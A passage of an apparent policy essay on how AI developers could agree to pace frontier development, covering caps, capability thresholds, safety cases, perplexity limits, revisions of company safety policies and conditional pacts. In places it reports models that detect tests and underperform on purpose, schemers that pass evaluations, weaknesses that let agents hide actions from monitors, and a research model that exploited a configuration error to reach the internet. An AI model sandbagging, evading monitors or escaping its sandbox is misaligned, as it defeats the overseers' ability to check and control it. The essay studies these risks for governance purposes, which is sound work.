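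Requiring publication could also make safety research less relevant to the models that matter, because researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's best algorithms if they would then have to reveal them. The AI Futures Project is unsure how to weigh this drawback against the benefits of publishing. It suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it to 25% if the arrangement works.

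Finally, a cap may create an overhang of unused capacity. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training lead to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A cap that moves computers from research to serving customers makes catching up more likely, because the developer can move them back. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore prefers caps that rise over time, at a rate policymakers can adjust, to a pause with fixed dates. Nobody knows in advance when slowing down will be most useful, and a pause that comes too early could leave the same amount of time for the dangerous period, or less.

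## Choosing the condition for going ahead

Once Alder and Birch have chosen which step to hold back, they need a rule for when the wait ends. They could set a date, measure how capable the model is, let a named body decide, or require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is unclear, because different rules then favour different partners.

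### Four rules

A date is the easiest condition to check. Nobody has to prove anything when it arrives, so anyone who wants to wait longer has to make the case. The work goes ahead even if the safety evidence is unclear, and alarming evidence stops it only if the agreement provides for that. A developer can exploit the rule by choosing a date before which it could not have gone ahead anyway, or by doing no safety work while it waits. Anthropic has set a January 2027 date for its next pretraining run, but Amodei has said the company will wait longer if its safety work is behind, which Anthropic itself would judge.

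A capability threshold is a measured level of ability beyond which further steps require stated safeguards. Below the threshold a developer may continue, so anyone who wants it to stop has to show that its model has crossed the threshold. Because the threshold doesn't define when work may resume after that, the partners also need a standard for the safeguards, such as a monitor that misses no more than one in 20 planted violations.

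Measurements can be too imprecise to show which side of a threshold a model is on. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the threshold were 24 hours, the model would be allowed under the best estimate but stopped under the upper end of the interval, so an agreement has to specify which figure applies. A developer can also deliberately lower a model's score by testing an early version or by withholding tools the model would have in real use. A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

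A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so unclear evidence should count against the developer. Whether it does depends on who has to accept the case. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) describes an American bill that would let carmakers certify their own safety cases and put as many as 90,000 automated vehicles on the road, up from 2,500. An AI developer with the same right could approve its own model whenever it was in a hurry. Outside review helps, but thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He claims Anthropic has already shown that it will, if necessary, write one document to satisfy California's AI safety law and a different one for its real policy.

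If a named body decides, its mandate determines who has to prove what. Lifland quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block a model if it presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Under that wording, a developer can go ahead unless the government shows that the risk is unacceptable. If every step needed approval first, the burden of proof would fall on the developer. A body can weigh unclear evidence better than a formula can, and it can allow part of a step. But companies can lobby it, withhold information from it, or ignore it if it has no power over them. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

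### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, set out how to combine thresholds with safeguards in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment says that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to build them. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help.

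People who doubt the danger can accept such a promise because they give up little if the capability never appears. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to government action on automated AI research. They want such action to be cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if the risks prove unlikely.

Companies had begun making commitments of this kind before Karnofsky's paper. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), several began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and 16 companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every policy METR studied for its first report, in August 2024, used capability thresholds.

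Each policy covers only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a collective version, in which all frontier developers would pause certain research and development if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The 2026 proposals return to the idea of a common rule.

### Amodei's checkpoints

Amodei would put the if-then structure into law. He wants developers to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wants to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match, as Lifland quotes him. In effect, developers would have to show that their safety work had kept up before they could go ahead. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his September plan similarly,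 with safeguards due before a company deploys a model or uses it to train a successor.

In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should confirm that companies had taken enough time over this work. His checkpoints would therefore have evaluators and, if Congress agreed, an enforcer, but they do not yet have a measure. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of particular capabilities to a single score, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete alternative.

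### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposes two principles. The first is to limit how far AI may exceed people. OpenAI argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques increases and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

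A developer could satisfy the second principle, with a working monitor and an aligned model, and still violate the first because its model was further ahead of people than the limit allowed. OpenAI leaves society to decide how far ahead is too far and does not suggest how society would do so.

OpenAI wants to use a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

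### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

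OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number. It does not say which kind of logarithm it uses, but natural logarithms are usual, and the third column assumes them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
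| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New capabilities that nobody can yet name |

The step from the unnamed model to the next range is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though the differences look small.

### Why OpenAI wants a common score

Pachocki's main argument is that models gain new abilities as they get better at prediction, and nobody can say in advance which ones. A developer that tests only for known dangers may therefore miss a new one. Tests of particular skills also become outdated. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout.

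He also wants a measure that works no matter how much of the research AI does. He thinks AI could produce a rapid run of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models recently did in mathematics. Perplexity should reflect these improvements whether people or AI made them, while a limit on computing power might not. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

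The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Lee reports METR estimates that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a human about 4 minutes, while GPT-5.2 could complete tasks that take about 6 hours. A perplexity limit would have allowed this roughly ninetyfold increase. If developers agreed on such a limit now, they could stop pretraining just short of it and put their effort into later stages of training.

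Comparing companies' models is also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, and each needs 40 bits to correct its predictions. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the first scores 2 bits per token and the second 1.6, so the second looks better. Both score 0.4 bits per byte, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests using that measure for this reason. Microsoft has published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its own base model, which is comparable with OpenAI's scores only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way.

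That test data is OpenAI's internal code, so a common limit would need a different text that every developer could use and none could train on. A limit would also give developers an unusual incentive to make their models look weak on the test. A company could, for instance, leave material resembling the test out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

Finally, no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. OpenAI expects small gains near that floor to correspond to large leaps in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Evenly spaced thresholds could therefore become more dangerous as models improve.

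Even so, a flawed score can show whether one company's models are improving faster than before, which is how thezvi would use it at first. Anthropic has not published its own scores, and thezvi suggests that securities law may prevent it from doing so before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share listing ends. Perplexity seems inadequate as the only threshold, because developers already know how to get around it.

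### Monitorability, and what is still open

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability (how well people can tell what a model is doing and why) because monitoring has been getting harder. Monitorability also seems a sensible place to start because alignment tests are of little use if models recognise them.

Pachocki suggests that developers could pass the first limit after reaching a milestone such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written chain of thought. Neither he nor the company has proposed a number for the limit, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the essay does not specify the milestone, how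 to measure it or who would verify it. The statement of 30 November did not supply these details, and Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) adds that it does not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A company could endorse both principles today without changing anything it does. They are a reasonable basis for negotiating, but they don't yet contain any commitment a partner could break.

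### The dispute over safety cases

Amodei and OpenAI both want the decision to go ahead to depend on whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough. The AI Futures Project's post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* opposes this. It appears to be the 30 November essay by two of the project's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, that Common Dreams summarises in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their argument, with its unstated steps filled in, has four premises.

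1. *Someone has to judge each model.* If developers may proceed whenever a model is safe enough, somebody must decide whether it is. Amodei and OpenAI would accept this. OpenAI says itself that applying its standards will require some judgement.

2. *Nobody can judge this reliably.* Westover and Sheffield say that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's potential future dangers. *AI Companies Are Unlikely to Make High-Assurance Safety Cases* gives an idea of the difficulty. It discusses scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals, and notes that reaching an 80% chance of safety may be much easier than becoming very confident. To get from a 20% risk to the 0.25% that it uses as a target, a developer would need evidence about 100 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not.

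Current tests supply much weaker evidence. OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez. Suppose a scheming model recognises half of its tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in the rest. A pass is then only twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and it lowers a 20% risk of scheming to 11%. Seven passes would be enough if they were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

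OpenAI could reply that its question is easier, because engineers can plant violations and count how many a monitor catches without predicting everything a model might do. This is a good reply if the planted violations resemble real ones. Amodei could reply that evaluators who work inside a company see its training methods and ordinary use as well as its tests, which should improve their judgement, though probably not a hundredfold.

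3. *Regulators will approve models anyway.* The argument needs this premise, because a regulator that rejected every uncertain case would stop development altogether, which would be stricter than any of the AI Futures Project's caps. Amodei could therefore answer that uncertainty is a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. His own wording puts it on the government, however, and a government that feared losing to China would be under pressure to give way. OpenAI resolved a similar doubt in its own favour when it released Astra.

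4. *A false approval is worse than none.* Westover and Sheffield warn that companies could continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". The public might relax, and a company might point to the approval when someone asked it to wait. Amodei could reply that a regulator able to block the worst models is still better than none. Their colleague Lifland agrees. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current science, but supports the power to block because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

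The dispute is therefore mostly about which rule to rely on most. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on computing power because they do not require anyone to judge a model's safety. This argument is strong while the second premise holds, but the title's "right now" suggests that safety cases could become more useful as the science improves. Partners who adopt a cap still need a way to judge a model that seems dangerous, since the cap would not stop it.

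### An unclear test

Suppose Alder and Birch are building a model together again and have repaired much of their monitor. They have agreed that any model with a log-perplexity below 0.75 needs a monitor that misses at most one in 20 planted violations. Their new model scores 0.74.

The engineers plant 40 violations and the monitor misses two, which is exactly one in 20. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Both misses came from the 20 trials in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test, so the monitor missed one in ten in the trials that are probably most like real use. Birch thinks the monitor has passed and Alder thinks it has failed.

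| Rule | What the partners should do |
|---|---|
| Date, 1 March | Use the model from 1 March, whatever the test found |
| Capability threshold with a standard for the monitor | Go ahead if the best estimate from all 40 trials counts; wait if the upper end of the range counts, or only the 20 unrecognised trials |
| Safety case accepted by an outside reviewer | Wait, because the developers have not shown that the monitor is good enough |
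| Safety case accepted by the developers themselves | Probably go ahead if Birch can accept it alone; wait if Alder must agree |
| Body that may block an unacceptable risk | Go ahead unless the body can show that the risk is unacceptable |
| Body that must approve each step | Wait for its decision |

OpenAI's principles would not settle the matter, because they contain no standard for the monitor. Amodei's proposal might well allow the model to go ahead, since two misses in 40 hardly prove an unacceptable risk.

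Alder and Birch could have avoided most of this argument by adding a sentence to their agreement saying what to do if the results were unclear. The sensible default is to wait and run more trials, since an accident would do much more harm than the delay. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below one in 20, they would need at least 59 trials that the model doesn't recognise as tests, with no misses. If the model recognises half of its tests, that means about 120 trials in all. In the meantime, a body with the power to allow part of a step could let the model work on the monitor, using isolated computers.

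However, if a later model detects every test, running more trials won't resolve the question, and a default of waiting for an answer will amount to a ban. So the agreement should also set a deadline for deciding whether to look for a different kind of evidence or give up on the model.

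## Making a promise to wait hold

When Alder and Birch promise to wait for a better monitor, they give up little, because their model is still in training and the monitor may well be ready first. Six months later the model is finished, the monitor still misses too many violations, and a competitor has just taken two of Birch's largest customers. Birch was sincere when it promised, but it now has far more to lose by waiting.

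The other partners' restraint can add to the temptation to break a promise to wait. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), every AI developer has an overwhelming incentive to defect "once others restrain". This is true in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game, where the danger is that a partner will stop trusting the others to wait. Birch may also break its promise without realising it, since a company under pressure can convince itself that an unclear test result is a pass.

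A promise to wait is likely to hold only if breaking it would leave the partner worse off than keeping it, even when waiting hurts most. A developer's simplest option is to commit first and hope that others follow.

### Going first alone

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg article, reports that competitors were rushing out their own models and that Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch anyway. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, although a week is a small part of any developer's lead.

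OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was only slightly longer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company stopped training after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

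The pause therefore produced real repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when they were good enough. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

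OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. If its lead over the next developer was three months, the 11-day pause used up about an eighth of it. Anthropic's six-week delay is much longer but less clearly a sacrifice, because the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of that rise came from index funds that had to buy the shares.

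One developer's pause can still change what its rivals do. Suppose four developers face the payoffs of the assurance game described earlier. Each gets 10 if all of them wait, −4 if it waits while another races, 6 if it alone races, and 0 if it races and another does too. Waiting has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all three others wait is above one half. If each of the others is 80% likely to wait, independently, that chance is 0.51, and waiting is slightly better. If each is 75% likely to wait, the chance is 0.42, and racing is better.

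Suppose that one of the four developers stops. Each of the remaining three now depends on only two others, and if each of those has a 75% chance of waiting, the chance that both wait is 56%. All three should then wait. But this works only if they can see that the first developer has stopped and expect it to stay stopped. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival could have kept waiting in the belief that OpenAI was still paused.

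### Leading by example

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on the pressure from recruits described earlier. He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee developers better once it can read detailed risk analyses. He stresses that the idea is not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

There is some evidence that safeguards spread this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Some companies later introduced comparable filters against requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI also took only hours to match the promise to admit embedded evaluators.

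Rivals are less likely to copy a delay than a filter, because adding a filter requires little sacrifice and may please customers and recruits. A rival that also delays loses time, and one that doesn't may win customers from the company that waited. In its statement on the day of Anthropic's pretraining delay, OpenAI proposed common limits but announced no delay of its own.

thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence. Amodei could reply that it needs to lead to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes in a footnote that the method still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not ahead. thezvi takes this to mean that Anthropic could race to the top from second place. That seems right, and a company willing to be second would also find it much easier to keep a promise to wait. thezvi also worries that the recruits may praise a practice because they think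 Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters.

### A written policy, and its revision

A company can also bind itself in writing before it knows what it would lose by waiting. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

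Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if others do not.

The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

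Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Some safeguards in the old policy may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

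The old pledge, read strictly, could have led to a pause that Anthropic had no way to end. The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Admitting the problem openly was better than weakening the definitions.

The critics' case is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage others to make similar promises, so its withdrawal may encourage them to withdraw too.

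Another problem with Anthropic's main argument is that every developer can use it. Suppose four companies would each wait if the others did. If each drops its pledge because the others might not wait, all four end up racing. The argument is a good reason to replace separate promises with a joint one, but a poor reason to drop promises altogether.

Since February, Anthropic has held Mythos back until June and has now postponed a training run, though the new policy did not obviously require either delay. But partners cannot plan around delays that are left to a company's discretion. They have also learned that Anthropic may revise a pledge before keeping it requires a sacrifice.

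### Exits

Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The last row below describes the case that the promises leave out:

| Situation when Anthropic has such a model, or nearly has one | What Anthropic promises |
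|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No delay, though it "would strongly consider" one |

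The last row is the most likely because the leading American companies are so close together. It is also when partners most need a promise. Even in the first row, Anthropic judges its own lead, and it does not say how many months would be significant.

It also judges when a model is highly capable. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed seems close to the second definition. But METR looked at well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and compares their progress with the fastest sustained progress made without much AI help. Honest readers could disagree about whether the promises already apply.

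OpenAI's exit works differently. Its Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards for dangerous capabilities, before deployment if a model's capability is "High" and during development as well if it is "Critical". The version announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would remain more protective than the rival.

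OpenAI's exit is better designed, because others can see a release but not what Anthropic believes about its lead. OpenAI would also have to announce that it was using the exit. However, a race could still lower standards if each company stayed just above a rival that kept lowering its own. And because OpenAI can rewrite the framework, a partner relying on this clause should check that it is still in force.

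A developer can escape a promise to wait by rewriting it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without meeting that promise in its original form. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later replied that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it once promised.

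In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the best defence of such revisions. He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. He thinks mature risk management could easily take decades if companies had to wait until they could justify every detail. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

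This is persuasive for test methods and technical safeguards, which nobody could have got right in 2023. It is less persuasive for the promise to wait, because a rival that holds back in reliance on that promise needs to know it will still be in force next month. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission, but Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A company could remain free to improve its tests and still promise, say, 90 days' notice before weakening its commitment to delay.

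Anthropic also publishes safety goals in a roadmap and grades its own progress towards them, but it says these are not hard commitments. One goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anyone can check whether the framework appears on time. If it doesn't, Anthropic will be somewhat embarrassed but need not delay anything.

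### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

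If a rival believed this, it could slow down near the end. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader 0.1 ahead chose a safety level of only 0.2, because enmity was 0.5. If an agreement to assist gave the second team a large enough share in the leader's success to reduce enmity to 0.1, the leader could take every precaution without fear of being overtaken.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and it would have to give up the race just when the prize seemed closest. The clause also depends on one project being recognisably ahead. When several companies are within a few months of each other, each may think the others should be helping it.

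OpenAI's recent statements fit poorly with the clause. In June, OpenAI (2026) said five core principles guide its work, the first of which is democratization. In November it wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work out common standards, and that it wanted many companies to succeed. A rival would be unwise to slow down in reliance on the 2018 promise, even though these statements do not formally withdraw it.

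### Coordinated pausing

None of these promises requires anything of the other companies. The employees' letter of July 2026, which Fortune (2026) quotes, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Alaga and Schuett had proposed one such tool in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works in five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
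2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step changes the incentives most. When only the developer that finds a danger has to stop, looking hard for danger puts it at a disadvantage. If its rivals have to stop too, it loses much less ground to them, but they may then prefer that nobody looks too hard. The partners therefore need common tests that no single company can weaken.

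Under this scheme, OpenAI would have told the other developers about the escape, and they would also have paused similar training and checked their own systems for the same flaws. Those checks could have been valuable because one flaw OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. All the developers would then have resumed training under a common standard.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a developer stop:

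| Version | What makes a developer stop |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure |
| Agreement among developers | A collective promise to pause under stated conditions |
| Shared auditor | A promise to pause if any model fails the tests that one auditor runs for all of them |
| Legal requirement | The law |

The voluntary version achieves little more than one developer going first alone, because the others can still ignore a failure that is not theirs. A shared auditor would help reduce mistrust between companies by applying the same tests to all of them. But both the agreement and the auditor raise questions of competition law. Either could also fail to start, because each company may hesitate to make a promise before the others do.

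### Signing on condition that the others sign

The partners can remove that hesitation by changing when the promise takes effect. Suppose that each of the four developers in the earlier example signs a document that binds nobody until all four have signed. Suppose also that none of them will wait without it. The payoffs become:

| A developer's choice | The other three all sign | At least one does not |
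|---|---|---|
| Sign | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now never a worse choice than refusing, however little the developer trusts the others. When each of them was 75% likely to wait, the developer's best choice was to race. If each is 75% likely to sign, signing is worth 4.2 points on average and refusing is worth zero.

Under the clause, no signatory loses 4 points by waiting while another developer races. Nor can a developer get 6 points by racing while the others wait, because its refusal to sign releases the others from their promise to wait. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that races alone gets 12 points, nobody gains by refusing to sign.

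For this to work, everyone must be able to see who has signed and to catch any signatory that secretly races, since secret racing brings back the loss of 4 for all the others. In the assurance game, a signatory has no reason to cheat, because it would get 6 points instead of 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would get 12 instead of 10, so a signature alone is not enough. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes verification, which lets the partners see what a defector is doing, from enforcement, which makes defection less profitable.

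The partners can partly enforce the pact themselves by resuming work when they catch one of them cheating. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are monthly and the pact is meant to last ten months. An honest signatory collects 10 points a month, or 100 in total. A cheat collects 12 a month until the others find out and nothing after that, so it comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. If inspectors would find it within two months, it would collect at most 24 points and do far worse than by keeping the pact.

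Anthropic's promises about its competitors look a little like a conditional signature, but its rivals have not signed anything, and they can't tell what would count as "strong evidence" that they are careful. Tech Trenches made a more general objection in June 2026, and again in December, when it called Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did so "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This is a serious problem when one company is known to refuse, as Meta does. Such a pledge still has some value, because if all the others have signed, it is clear who is preventing the pact from starting.

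### How many signatures are enough

Treaties often avoid giving everyone a veto by requiring only a minimum level of participation. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, took effect once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No early signatory had to cut emissions before enough others had joined. The United States stayed out, but Russia's ratification in 2004 was enough to bring the treaty into force. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 states on a list have ratified it, and nearly 30 years later it still had not.

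A lower requirement makes a pact easier to start but brings back some of the risk that the conditional signature removed. In the example, every waiting developer loses 4 points if even one developer keeps racing. Requiring three signatures out of four would therefore be a mistake unless the fourth developer was too far behind to do much damage. The rule should depend on who could overtake the signatories rather than on the number of signatures. For example, it could require every developer within six months of the frontier to sign, with a way to add those that catch up.

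*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that a halt must cover all of them, because if only the cautious ones stopped, the others would continue. But it predicts that the United States and China, if they agreed, could attract most other countries and hold back the rest, so an agreement between those two would be enough to begin.

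### How a pact unravels

Kyoto also shows the risk of leaving important parties out. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and its environment minister argued that the protocol could not work without covering the United States and China.

One departure can cause others, even among partners that wanted to stay. Suppose Alder and Birch have a pact with two more companies, Cedar and Elm. Cedar may leave if any partner has left, Birch if two have, and Alder if three have. Elm's new owners pull out for reasons of their own. That releases Cedar, whose departure releases Birch, whose departure releases Alder. If Birch's clause had required three departures, Alder and Birch would still be waiting after Elm and Cedar left.

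Partners therefore need to read all their exit clauses together, because each may look reasonable alone. A prudent lawyer might insist on a clause like Cedar's. A notice period also helps, because it gives the others time to persuade Elm to stay or to find out whether its departure threatens them.

There is a good argument for quick exits, however. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers verifiable agreements between states. A state that detects a breach can leave at once, so a cheat has little time to build a lead and less reason to try. This deterrent would fail only if a state could win a decisive advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours when verification is nearly instantaneous.

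Quick exits also make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose each of four partners has a 5% chance per quarter of wrongly appearing to cheat. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 56%. If any alarm released everyone immediately, the pact would probably collapse within a year even though nobody had broken it. A sensible compromise is to allow a quick exit after a confirmed breach, set a short deadline for confirming breaches, and require longer notice for leaving for any other reason.

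A fixed end date can also cause a pact to break down early. In the ten-month example, suppose inspectors need two months to detect cheating. A partner that starts cheating with less than about 2.4 months left will gain, because most or all of the remaining time will pass before anyone responds. If the other partners expect this, they may stop waiting earlier, which gives everyone a reason to cheat earlier still. Partners can reduce the problem by tying the end of the pact to a safety condition, or by renewing it well before it expires.

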